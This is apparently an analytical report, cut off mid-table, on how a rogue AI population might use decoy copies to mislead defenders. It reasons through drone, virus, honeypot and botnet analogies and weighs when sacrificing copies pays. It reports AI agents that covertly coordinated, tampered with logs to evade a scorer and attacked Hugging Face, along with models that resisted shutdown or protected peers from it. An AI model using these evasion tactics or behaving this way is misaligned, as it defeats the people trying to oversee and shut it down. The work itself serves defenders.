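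Decoys make the interception rate hard to interpret. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, and 886 hits. Anokhin treats the other 4,245 drones as intercepted, which gives a rate of 83%. But if strike drones made all the hits, Ukraine stopped only 71% of them, and nearly half of its interceptions (2,066) were decoys. The strike-drone rate could be slightly higher, because some decoys carry small explosive charges and may have caused some of the hits.

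The reported rate then rose from 80.2% in December to 89.9% in March, according to Ukrainian defense ministry figures cited in Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). A larger share of decoys could have caused part of such a rise without any improvement in air defense. If decoys had gone from 40% to 60% of launches while 29% of strike drones still got through, Anokhin's rate would have risen from 83% to 88%.

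This can be checked using the published shares. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, reported that 987 drones got through in December. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, reported 722 for April. The lower figure in the last column applies if every drone that got through was armed, and the higher one applies if armed drones and decoys got through at the same rate.

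| Month | Drones launched | Decoys | Reported interception rate | Possible rate for armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38% | 81% | 69–81% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% | 89% | 83–89% |

The two ranges don't overlap, so Ukraine's defenses probably got better at stopping armed drones, unless decoys are harder to bring down than Shaheds. This check is possible because Ukrainian analysts publish the share of decoys each month. Nobody could tell from the interception rate alone whether the defenses had improved or the share of decoys had changed.

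Later figures show that an average interception rate can mislead for reasons other than decoys. The rate fell from 90.1% in June 2026 to 86.8% in July, and *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) attributes this mainly to faster, jet-powered drones. In one week in late November, the rate was 83%, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine stopped 77.4% of the jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of everything else. The 91% figure combines ordinary Shaheds with decoys, so it still doesn't show how many ordinary Shaheds got through.

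It is harder to tell whether the decoys saturate Ukraine's defenses. If they did, a larger share of strike drones should get through in large attacks, but Anokhin found the reverse. Only 8% of strike drones hit anything in some of the largest and deepest attacks, compared with 70–80% in some attacks of 100–200 drones. The comparison isn't fair, because defenders have less time to respond to strikes near the front or the border. The large attacks also include missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones' more important purpose in them is to exhaust air defenses so that the missiles get through. Ukraine intercepted only 17% of ballistic missiles in April 2026, but Welsch thinks a shortage of American interceptors after heavy use in the Iran conflict probably contributed. The decoys might have contributed too, but it's unclear from these figures how much.

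The cost of each interception matters as much as the cost of the decoy. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000–5,000 and succeed 68% of the time on average. If Ukraine sends another after each miss, a kill costs about $4,400–7,400 on average. That is more than a Gerbera costs but a small fraction of the price of a Shahed, so Ukraine can afford to shoot at everything. But cost isn't the only limit. Frontliner reports that interceptor drones couldn't catch the jet-powered models, and that the maker of the PAC-3 interceptor, which Ukraine uses against ballistic missiles, can build at most 52 a month for all its customers. Defenders of computer networks could similarly cut the cost of takedowns by automating them and still have too few people for the cases that require a court.

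### Empty particles in hepatitis B

The most lopsided example is hepatitis B. Infected cells release complete virus particles, which contain DNA and can infect other cells, along with far more incomplete ones. Hu and Liu (2017), in *Complete and Incomplete Hepatitis B Virus Particles*, report about a billion complete particles per milliliter of a patient's blood. Particles made only of the virus's surface proteins can outnumber them 100,000 to one. Empty virions, which also have the inner shell but no DNA, outnumber them about 100 to one.

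Estimates of the first ratio vary widely. *Hepatitis B Surface Antigen Isoforms* gives 10,000 to 100,000, while *Establishment of a Monoclonal Antibody against Human NTCP* gives 100 to 1,000 for chronically infected patients. Even 100 is far more than the four decoys per working copy in the worked example.

The surface particles carry the proteins that many protective antibodies recognize. An antibody that attaches to an empty particle isn't available to stop a complete one. If empty particles outnumbered complete ones 100,000 to one and antibodies attached to both equally well, only about one antibody in 100,000 would reach an infectious target. *Establishment of a Monoclonal Antibody* cites laboratory work in which the particles weakened the neutralizing effect of antibodies but had little effect on the virus's entry into cells. Hu and Liu describe the functions of the incomplete particles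 as largely unknown. The virus might overproduce surface protein for other reasons and benefit by accident.

Absorption can also hide the body's effort. *Antibody Responses during Hepatitis B Viral Infection* explains that tests don't find free antibody against the surface protein until the infection is over. But antibody bound to that protein circulates during both acute and chronic infections, which suggests that the body starts producing it much earlier. A doctor who tested only for free antibody during the infection would conclude that there was no response. Kill counts are misleading in the opposite direction, because they include effort spent on decoys as progress.

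Some antibodies avoid the problem by being more selective. *Inhibition of preS1-hepatocyte interaction by an array of recombinant human antibodies* describes antibodies against preS1, the part of the virus's coat that attaches to liver cells. The decoy particles lack this part, which the virus needs to infect a cell, so these antibodies don't recognize the decoys and aren't used up by them. Defenders would likewise do well to look for signs of activity that a working copy needs and a low-resource decoy doesn't imitate.

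### When one action removes a whole class

Saturation works only if defenders must deal with targets one at a time. Extra instances absorb no effort if a single action works against all of them. An AI provider that recognized a pattern shared by all of a population's agents could cut them off together, whether there were 20 or 2,000. A patch for the flaw through which the population spread would similarly stop new infections, but it would not end copies that were already running.

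*Establishment of a Monoclonal Antibody* describes a biological counterpart to the patch, an antibody that blocks infection by attaching to NTCP, the receptor hepatitis B uses to enter liver cells. Because the antibody attaches to the patient's own cells, the virus can't use it up by releasing more empty particles.

A decoy can also reveal features it shares with the thing it imitates. The first hepatitis B vaccines consisted of surface particles purified from the blood of carriers (Ho, Jeevan-Raj and Netter, 2020, *Hepatitis B Virus (HBV) Subviral Particles as Protective Vaccines and Vaccine Platforms*). Particles of this kind may absorb antibodies during an infection, but they can also prepare an uninfected person to fight the virus. A seized decoy copy could help defenders in a similar way if it ran the same unusual software as the working copies, because one detection rule could then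 cover both. A population could avoid this by making its decoys different, but defenders could then tell them from working copies more easily.

In Ukraine, the closest equivalent to a class-wide action is an attack on production. Associated Press found that Russia builds both Shaheds and decoys at a factory in its Alabuga economic zone, so damage there could reduce the supply of both. Launches fell from 8,150 in May 2026 to 5,749 in June. Frontliner lists Ukrainian strikes on drone production among the possible reasons, along with depleted stocks, trouble obtaining parts and a switch to jet-powered models, so the strikes may have contributed little to the drop.

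A shared signature must not match legitimate software, which is difficult because many companies run the same freely available models that Palisade's agents copied. It must also lead to automatic removal. If a signature exposed 100 servers overnight but a person still had to persuade each host to shut a server down, the decoys would go on using up defenders' takedowns.

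## Feeding false signals: lessons from honeypots and botnets

Defenders use the copies they seize to estimate how many copies exist, where they run, what they can do and how they usually behave. Those estimates are reliable only if the captured copies resemble the ones still running. If most captured copies are decoys, they don't, and a decoy can go on misleading defenders long after its takedown. For example, if nearly every captured copy ran a small model at one hosting company, defenders might conclude that the population was weak and confined to that company, even if its working copies ran a stronger model elsewhere.

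The closest experiments involve honeypots, which are fake systems that defenders plant for intruders to find. In these experiments the defenders mislead the attackers, the reverse of a takedown campaign, in which rogue AIs would use decoys to mislead the defenders.

### Professional attackers among decoys

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed an experiment with 123 professional red-teamers, whom organizations pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. The researchers told participants to imagine they had already gained a foothold, then find and exploit weak machines and pass useful information to fictitious teammates. For about half the participants, the researchers added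 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half the participants, some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network.

The last column of the table counts detected attempts to use EternalBlue, an attack on Windows, against real computers. The researchers had left several real machines and decoys looking vulnerable to it.

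| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported, average | EternalBlue attempts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. Half the machines were decoys, and 52% of their commands that named a particular machine named a decoy, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy.

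The decoys also changed what participants believed about the real computers, which had the same weaknesses in every group. Among participants who faced decoys without a warning, equal numbers described the network as secure and as insecure in their final reports. Significantly fewer called it secure in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that participants without a warning blamed their tools or themselves when an attack failed, and kept retrying it.

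A warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although one participant complained that a network without a single decoy "was filled with deception". Combined with decoys, the warning seemed to hurt the attackers. They set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for unwarned attackers, and aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned attackers went looking for the deception. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group, but the researchers don't take this as a sign that the warning helped, because the warned participants kept setting off decoy alarms all day.

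*The Moonraker Study* (2020) found a similar effect when the deception was inside the computers. The deception kept participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. A day-long exercise may still exaggerate the benefit of decoys, since a real intruder could take weeks and would have more to lose by being careless.

### AI agents as the ones deceived

A honeypot can also let an attack succeed against a decoy. In November 2026, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues) tested a defense that planted fake pages and credentials around a web application. If someone took the bait or attacked a spot the defense had predicted, it moved them to an isolated copy of the application without telling them.

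One of the attackers was ARTEX, a framework that criminals and spies had begun using in real intrusions that summer. It broke into 35 of 60 applications when there was no defense. With the fullest version of the defense, its exploits again worked on 35 of 60, but all of them hit the isolated copy, so an attacker who counted working exploits would have seen no change. The exact match is partly luck, because the researchers kept only one run per task, and the exploits worked on 26 applications under a simpler version of the defense.

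ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. Claude Opus 4.8, the other attacker, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The researchers had told both attackers to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. They don't attribute the difference to the models alone, because the attackers also had different tools and instructions.

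*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), by the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human red-teamers and found that the models fell for deception more often. Horizon3.ai has a commercial interest in the subject, but Roh and colleagues' results also suggest that some AI attackers are easy to fool.

Bait works much less well when the attacker has a better target. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model a choice between several decoys and a genuine leaked key. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them and used the key to steal the records. Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been, and another small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions, which let the system identify and block it. But removing the leak had already stopped every theft, so the fake key improved detection but not prevention. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes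 a honeypot that adapts its answers to the attacker. According to Roh and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2% when the real flaw was still within reach.

This suggests that decoys would mislead a takedown campaign most when its investigators had no better lead. An investigator already tracing payments to a working copy would have little reason to chase a noisy server elsewhere.

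### When defenders are the ones deceived

Some of these results probably carry over to people hunting for rogue copies. The red-teamers attacked decoys because they had many machines to get through and knew little about each one, and defenders with hundreds of alerts would be in a similar position. The one red-teamer who identified decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and a defender who made that mistake would leave a working copy running.

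The deception might be even harder to notice when rogue AIs use the decoys and human defenders attack them. The red-teamers at least had a reason to be suspicious, because every attack they made on the decoys failed. Shutting down a decoy copy works just as shutting down a working copy does, so it is more like ARTEX's attacks on the isolated application, which succeeded but achieved nothing.

On the other hand, defenders would have much more to examine than the red-teamers did. A honeypot's owner controls the whole network, and in Roh and colleagues' tests the defense could read the application's source code while planning its lures. A rogue population would run on other people's machines, and their owners could hand over disks, traffic logs and billing records. Defenders could also compare captures for weeks, whereas the red-teamers worked alone for a single day.

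*SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) describes how hard it is to make a honeypot convincing while keeping the risk of running it low. A rogue population would face the same problem with its decoy copies. A copy that held genuine credentials or messages would be more convincing, but it would also give investigators more information.

Defenders may rely on AI tools to sort through captures, and those tools have some weaknesses that human analysts don't. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes decoys and traps that exploit the biases and limited memory of language models. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an AI agent doing legitimate work found the planted key, used it in place of the valid key it already had, and lost access. A defender's agent could make a similar mistake with a planted clue, so defenders would need to check its conclusions against evidence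 from outside the captured machine.

### How botnet counts went wrong

Botnet researchers have tried for years to count copies of a program that they could not observe directly. The Storm spam botnet was especially hard to count because its members found each other without a central server. Each infected computer kept a list of other members and shared it on request. Researchers could build a crawler that requested one computer's list, contacted every computer on it, and repeated the process until it found no new members.

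Published estimates of Storm's size reached 50 million. In 2008, Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues showed in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* how much these estimates depended on what researchers counted. The table also includes Torpig, a botnet that stole passwords and bank details. Another team controlled it for ten days in early 2009, until its operators issued an update that shut the team out.

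| Botnet and period | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, a typical day | Network identifiers | More than 900,000 |
| Storm, a typical day | Internet addresses | More than 300,000 |
| Storm, a typical day | Infected computers | Probably fewer than 40,000 |
| Torpig, ten days | Internet addresses | 1,247,642 |
| Torpig, ten days | Infected computers | 182,800 |

Part of Storm's excess came from false peers, which were entries for computers that were not infected or did not exist. Other researchers and people trying to disrupt the botnet had added them. On one day in April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven outside parties on the network, including one in Germany that flooded it with thousands of fake addresses. Their own crawler used a new random identifier for every message, so over time it would have looked like millions of bots to anyone else counting.

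Kanich and colleagues removed entries that never answered and peers that announced new members implausibly fast. This lowered the count, but they warned that an operator could exploit such filtering by making some bots behave oddly, since researchers might mistake them for other researchers' machines and exclude them. Defenders who discarded every suspicious-looking copy as a decoy would likewise risk overlooking real ones.

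Storm's operators did not plant the false peers, so the case shows how easily someone could inflate a count but is little evidence of whether a botnet would choose to. Torpig's counts were inaccurate without any deception. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new IP addresses, and one infected computer used 694 of them in ten days. Elsewhere, whole offices shared an address, so 9,336 infected computers appeared behind 2,753 addresses.

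These errors also distorted estimates of where the infections were. Germany had twice as many Torpig addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many infected computers, because German providers changed addresses more often. Shorter counting periods reduced the error, and within a single hour the number of addresses and the number of infected computers differed by only about 1%. Defenders counting AI instances could similarly count one instance several times if it moved between servers, and the error would grow with the length of the counting period.

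Some malware deliberately misleads investigators. XLoader, a program that steals passwords, contacts false command servers as well as its real one, so most of the servers it contacts are false leads. Raspberry Robin, a worm known for spreading through USB drives, can deliver a decoy payload when it detects that an analyst is running it in a test environment. An analyst who stopped there could mistake a serious infection for a minor nuisance. Both programs exploit analysts' assumption that a captured sample behaves the same way in the laboratory as elsewhere, though neither sacrifices a copy to protect the others.

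### A detector that learns to find decoys

False signals could do lasting damage if defenders used their captures to train an automated detector. Suppose they capture 410 copies in a week, without knowing that 400 are decoys and 10 are working copies. They are choosing between a rule that detects noisy network scanning, which most of the decoys do, and one that detects quiet coordination between copies, which most of the working copies do. They want the rule that recognizes as many of the 410 as possible.

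The lower half of the table shows what each rule would find the following week if the population then had 400 decoys and 40 working copies and the rules performed as they did on the captures.

| | Scanning rule | Coordination rule |
|---|---|---|
| Captured decoys recognized | 380 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Captured working copies recognized | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All captures recognized | 93% | 12% |
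| Decoys found the next week | 380 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Working copies found the next week | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Kill count for the next week | 384 | 76 |

The scanning rule looks far better on the captures, so the defenders adopt it. Its kill count is then five times what the coordination rule's would have been, but it misses 36 of the 40 working copies. The new captures are 99% decoys. Retraining on them would specialize the detector further in decoys, and it would appear to work in every test on recent captures. Even a detector that missed every working copy could recognize 98% of the original 410 captures.

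If defenders could tell which captures were working copies, they could judge the rules on those alone. But they would have only ten examples, and those ten were probably noisier or more careless than the working copies still running, because defenders managed to catch them. Statistical estimates of how many copies remain can have the same bias.

Defenders would learn more from a check that doesn't depend on the detector. They could inspect machines at random, including ones that had raised no alarm, to see what the detector had missed. But this takes a lot of work when copies are rare. If one machine in 10,000 held a copy, defenders would have to inspect about 100,000 machines to find ten copies. They could reduce the work by sampling only where copies are likely to run, such as rented servers with powerful graphics processors, but they would miss any copies running elsewhere.

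### What false signals give away

A false signal has to agree with other decoys and with everything else defenders can observe, because a single inconsistency can expose many fakes. Storm's false peers are the clearest example. A flaw in Storm's software limited genuine bots to 32,767 of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ identifiers that the network allowed. The outsiders who added false peers apparently didn't know this and chose identifiers from the whole range, so Kanich and colleagues could reject almost all of their entries at once.

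The flaw also let them test their earlier methods. On one mixed network, where Storm shared its connections with file-sharing programs, a rule based on the data that computers published had labeled 94% of them as infected, when the true share was 35%. Another rule had identified only one infected computer. Defenders of AI systems could likewise check their other detection rules against a feature that the population did not know it was revealing.

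AI agents can leave such evidence even when they try to hide it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that required an attacking agent to write short texts, such as a reason for changing a server's settings. They used the writing and any name the agent gave for itself to identify which of 15 models it was, with about 90% accuracy. When they told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models. A population of copies might therefore struggle to disguise which model it used if defenders could see enough of its writing.

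Detecting inconsistencies takes deliberate effort. In Roh and colleagues' tests, ARTEX became suspicious of one page because the page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed. But it questioned the planted secret in only 7 of the 55 runs where one turned up. In five runs it called one item a decoy but still reported another planted secret as genuine. Specific clues can help a great deal. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI attacker that correctly identified 97% of a set of honeypots when its instructions included such clues, compared with 19% without them.

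Exposing the decoys would not necessarily lead defenders to the working copies. If a population would plant the same clues no matter where its working copies ran, the clues would not help defenders find those copies. The decoys would still indicate the population's resources, since 400 in a week would mean it could get enough machines or accounts to run 400 copies. If the decoys were complete copies, defenders might find nothing false on the machines and instead have to examine how the copies communicated with the rest of the population.

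## When giving up a copy pays

Unlike a lizard's tail, a complete decoy copy might resist being destroyed. Even a willing decoy might leave the population worse off if its capture helps defenders more than the distraction helps the working copies. Biologists have long asked why any creature would die for others, since natural selection should remove that tendency unless something makes up for the loss.

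### Hamilton's rule and exact copies

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation for self-sacrifice among animals in 1964. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal sacrifice itself can still spread if the sacrifice saves enough relatives that carry it. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors the sacrifice when *rb* > *c*. Here *c* is the number of offspring the animal gives up, *b* is the number of additional offspring its relatives have as a result, and *r*, or relatedness, measures how much more likely the animal and its relatives are to share a gene than two random members of the population. Relatedness is one-half for full siblings, so selection favors giving up two offspring to help a full brother only if he has more than four extra as a result.

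For exact copies, *r* is 1 and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*, which means the population gains whenever losing one copy saves more than one other on average. In the earlier saturation example, the population gave up 4 working copies to run low-resource decoys, which saved 14 others.

However, Hamilton's rule describes what selection favors over many generations, while a copy of a trained model would act on the goals its training and instructions had given it. Its decision to accept destruction would depend less on *r* than on how much it values other copies' success relative to its own. If it values them equally, saving two copies is reason enough to give itself up. If it values their success a tenth as much as its own, it would have to save more than ten, and if its only goal is to complete its own task, it would not give itself up for any number of copies.

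### Same weights, different tasks

Two instances with identical weights can have different goals. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of one model that plays the red, blue and green players in a game. If training rewards each color's moves only for that color's score, the red player has no direct incentive to help the green one.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* applies this to a model that has come to want reward for its own sake. Such a model would lose by helping another copy if it wanted reward only for its current run, but it would probably cooperate if it wanted reward for every instance that shares its weights. The post tentatively puts 55% on the narrower goal and 45% on the broader one for near-future models of this kind, based on judgment rather than an experiment. Developers will probably score each instance on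 its own part of a shared project, so helping others would reduce an instance's own reward. But training text usually treats all instances of an AI as one thing with one name, which could lead an instance to identify with the rest.

How readily models cooperate also varies with their training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold range in cooperation rates. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69–71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5–6.3% of the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often contributed less to a common pool than other models. Both studies used games in which only points were at stake, so they are weak evidence about whether a copy would accept being shut down.

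Research suggests that whether an instance resists shutdown may depend more on its task than on any wish to survive. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when instructed not to. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced the behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish its main task. The resistance stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. By this account, a copy whose only task was to be found would have no reason to resist a takedown, though one interrupted during useful work might.

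### Ants outside the nest and infected bacteria

The Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* closes its nest entrance at sunset. *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers* (Tofilski, Couvillon and colleagues, 2008) reports that one to eight workers finish the job from the outside and die as a result. Unlike a honeybee that stings an intruder, these ants die before any attack has begun. Francis Ratnieks, a co-author of the study, says in *Puzzle of ants' suicide mission to protect the nest* (2008) that the closed entrance may keep out other ants, parasites, predators or floodwater.

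Each colony has many thousands of workers, so the nightly loss is small. Discover's *Brazilian Ants Sacrifice a Few Relatives Each Day for the Greater Good* includes Tofilski's conjecture that the ants outside might be old or sick, which would make their deaths even less harmful to the colony.

A worker that shirked by slipping inside early would live longer but gain little in evolutionary terms, because ant workers typically have no offspring. In many social insects, workers also destroy eggs laid by other workers, which biologists call policing. Atkinson's *Insect policing carries costs* describes an analysis of 50 species of ants, bees and wasps by Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller. They concluded that the number of reproducing workers a colony tolerates depends on how much those workers harm it. Because policing makes a worker less likely to have offspring later, the worker gives up less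 by dying. According to *Queens stay, workers leave*, individuals that are likely to breed later avoid dangerous jobs such as defense.

Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, a defense called abortive infection. The infection triggers a self-destruct mechanism, often a toxin that the cell normally keeps in check, and the cell dies before the virus can finish copying itself. The virus would usually have killed the cell anyway, so the cell loses very little by dying early, and it protects its neighbors from the new viruses it would have released. Chapuisat describes something similar in the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, whose workers leave the nest to die alone when a fungus infects them.

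A mutant bacterium without the self-sacrifice mechanism doesn't necessarily do better. If bacteria grow in clumps, the viruses it releases first infect its neighbors, which are mostly close relatives with the same defect. In a well-stirred liquid, the viruses spread through the whole population, so mutants do less harm to their relatives and the defense is harder to maintain.

A rogue population might have neither protection, because its instances could all copy themselves, unlike most ant workers, and could weigh their options, unlike a bacterium. But the animals and bacteria suggest that a population would most readily give up copies with little left to lose, such as an instance whose stolen account was about to expire. Taking down such a copy would barely harm the population.

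### The OpenAI agents that ended their own runs

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI made this kind of choice without any human asking them to. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

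OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of others in a shared software repository. On July 8, one of them used the repository to set up a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

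The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They called such agents "poisoned" and put much of their effort into trying to get around the check, including by tampering with records of their own actions.

The agents could learn some of what they wanted to know only if some of them risked failing their own tasks. Scoring began after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended its run, so no agent could watch the scorer. Agent 49903 suggested leaving a script that would report to the board when scoring began. If the script malfunctioned, the agent that left it could fail its task, and it would never see the result either way. Several agents near the end of their budgets still tried it.

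A coordinating agent later appointed "recruiters" to find more volunteers among agents with little budget left. One recruit's script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other volunteers agreed to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether a modified version would take its place. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail. One got permission to proceed on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another agent tried to restart its own software environment and never reported back. The others soon warned everyone not to try the same thing.

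Some agents hesitated. One promised to disable its program, then tried to put off the experiment for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, and that the information would save hundreds of others. The hesitant agent appears to have agreed, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment. An agent with a very large budget left also worried about giving up its chance, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

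Agent 49903 had proposed the experiment that others ran at their own risk, but decided not to run it itself. It had prepared a more ambitious version of its own script, then deleted it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, and it thought it still had something to lose. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, so their different choices probably had more to do with their situations than with their weights.

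Agents that thought their own score was already lost expected to lose the least by sacrificing themselves, but many of them were wrong. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents feared, so a poisoned agent could have passed with the flag it had. Some agents therefore gave up a score they could still have received, partly because others kept telling them it was gone. In a rogue population, a coordinating copy might persuade others that they were about to be caught, whether or not it was true.

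The group gained information about the scorer from these runs, but they were not decoys, because no agent ended its run so that humans would find it in place of another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. Ending a run was also a much smaller loss than having a server seized, because it left the model's weights and the other agents untouched. The incident is evidence that instances can organize sacrifices for a group and will sometimes accept them, but not that they would do so to mislead defenders.

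Self-interest explains much of the cooperation. Among 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period, an automated classification found that 97 were interested in the scorer, which mattered for their own tasks, and only 21 in helping their peers or the group. But self-interest doesn't explain why an agent would help after its own chance was gone. *Reward sacrifice generalizes* suggests that OpenAI trained the model in teams and rewarded the team's result, which taught it to accept individual losses. OpenAI says it isolates agents in most training but lets some delegate work and communicate. *Liquid intelligence* proposes instead that such agents barely distinguish their own text from another agent's, so they take up a peer's project as if it were their own. Neither idea has been tested on this model. If team training is the cause, other models trained to work in teams may have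 the same tendency, even if nobody intended it.

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents free-riding on the work of others. But they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting accounts may make the group look better coordinated than it was.

### Models that protect other models

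A population that uses decoys also needs its other copies to let the decoys be destroyed, and some models are reluctant to do that. In 2026, Potter and colleagues gave models tasks such as grading another AI agent's work, where a low grade would get that agent shut down. Some models inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism or moved the other agent's weights to a different server.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five models and found the same tendency, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The models protected an agent more often if they had worked well with it before. They protected a human employee who would lose a job about as much, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. According to Fortune (2026), Potter and colleagues had suggested a general aversion to harming other agents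 as one possible explanation.

This tendency could make decoys harder to use. A copy that tries to save a trusted peer from shutdown would be a poor choice to manage decoys, and it might expose itself by intervening. It might also be willing to take a peer's place, but none of the scenarios let the models do so.

### What exposure costs

Even if every copy cooperates, decoys use up the population's resources. The most predictable expense is computing power. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give for their largest model, ten complete decoys would cost $1,200–1,920 a day. The population also loses the access that each decoy used to run. A hosting company that finds a decoy may close the account, block the payment method and fix the flaw that let it in. Working copies may depend on the same account, payment method or flaw.

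A decoy that attracts attention can also start a search that would not have happened otherwise. The OpenAI incident shows how much the consequences depend on the response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. Staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, so the agents lost little by being exposed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and withdrew it even from its own researchers, so the conduct of several hundred instances led to the shutdown of every instance. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the machines. Defenders facing a scattered rogue population would not have that control, but a cloud provider alarmed by one decoy could still remove every copy it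 was hosting.

A captured copy may also expose its weights. This does the population little harm if it runs a model that anyone can download, as Palisade's agents did. If it runs a stolen or modified model, one seizure gives defenders the same weights that every working copy uses. Even after the population replaced the decoy, defenders could run the model in a laboratory, learn how it responds to being searched for, and test their detection tools on it.

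Keys and logs can identify other copies. At OpenAI, investigators recovered about 1.2 million entries from the message board and could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it. They could tell which agents gave orders to which others and estimated that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A decoy with access to a similar board could lead defenders to the most important copies. Some of the OpenAI agents began signing their messages cryptographically because anyone could post under another's name. If defenders seized a copy's signing key, they could send messages that the rest of the population would trust.

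Reading such records takes effort, which limits the damage. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services over six days and still found parts of the record hard to interpret. A rogue population's records would probably also be less complete than the transcripts in that case, because OpenAI had kept those on its own systems.

### Decoys compared with staying hidden

The alternative to decoys is to run fewer, quieter copies and hope that nobody searches for them. Suppose a population has 20 working copies and can't replace any. Without a search, defenders find 1% of them each week by accident. A search raises this to 10%, or to 5% if decoys take up half of the searchers' effort.

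| Situation | Working copies ended each week | Working copies left after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no decoys | 1% | 18 |
| Decoys set off a search | 5% | 12 |
| Search already under way, no decoys | 10% | 7 |
| Search already under way, decoys added | 5% | 12 |

With decoys, this population loses 6 working copies if nobody was looking for it and saves 5 if somebody was. Staying hidden is therefore better until a search begins. A population that grows quickly may not be able to stay hidden, because rapid copying also leaves traces, and decoys would then add less to the risk of discovery.

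The table assumes that captured decoys reveal nothing. Suppose instead that defenders seize five decoys a week during the search, and that one in 20 leads them to a working copy they would otherwise have missed. About 10 working copies would remain after ten weeks, still more than the 7 that would survive without decoys. If one in five did, only 4 would remain. Above a break-even rate of about one in eight, the decoys would hurt the population on balance, even if defenders never learned to tell them from working copies before seizing them.

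## What a kill count measures when some of the dead are decoys

Defenders who can't sort the instances they destroy have only a total to follow from week to week. Suppose that at the start of a week the population has *D* decoys and *W* working copies, and that during the week defenders take down a share *d* of the decoys and a share *w* of the working copies. Their kill count for the week is

*K* = *dD* + *wW*

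They know *K* but none of the four quantities on the right. The table describes three populations that would each produce 410 kills in a week.

| Decoys | Share killed | Working copies | Share killed | Kills |
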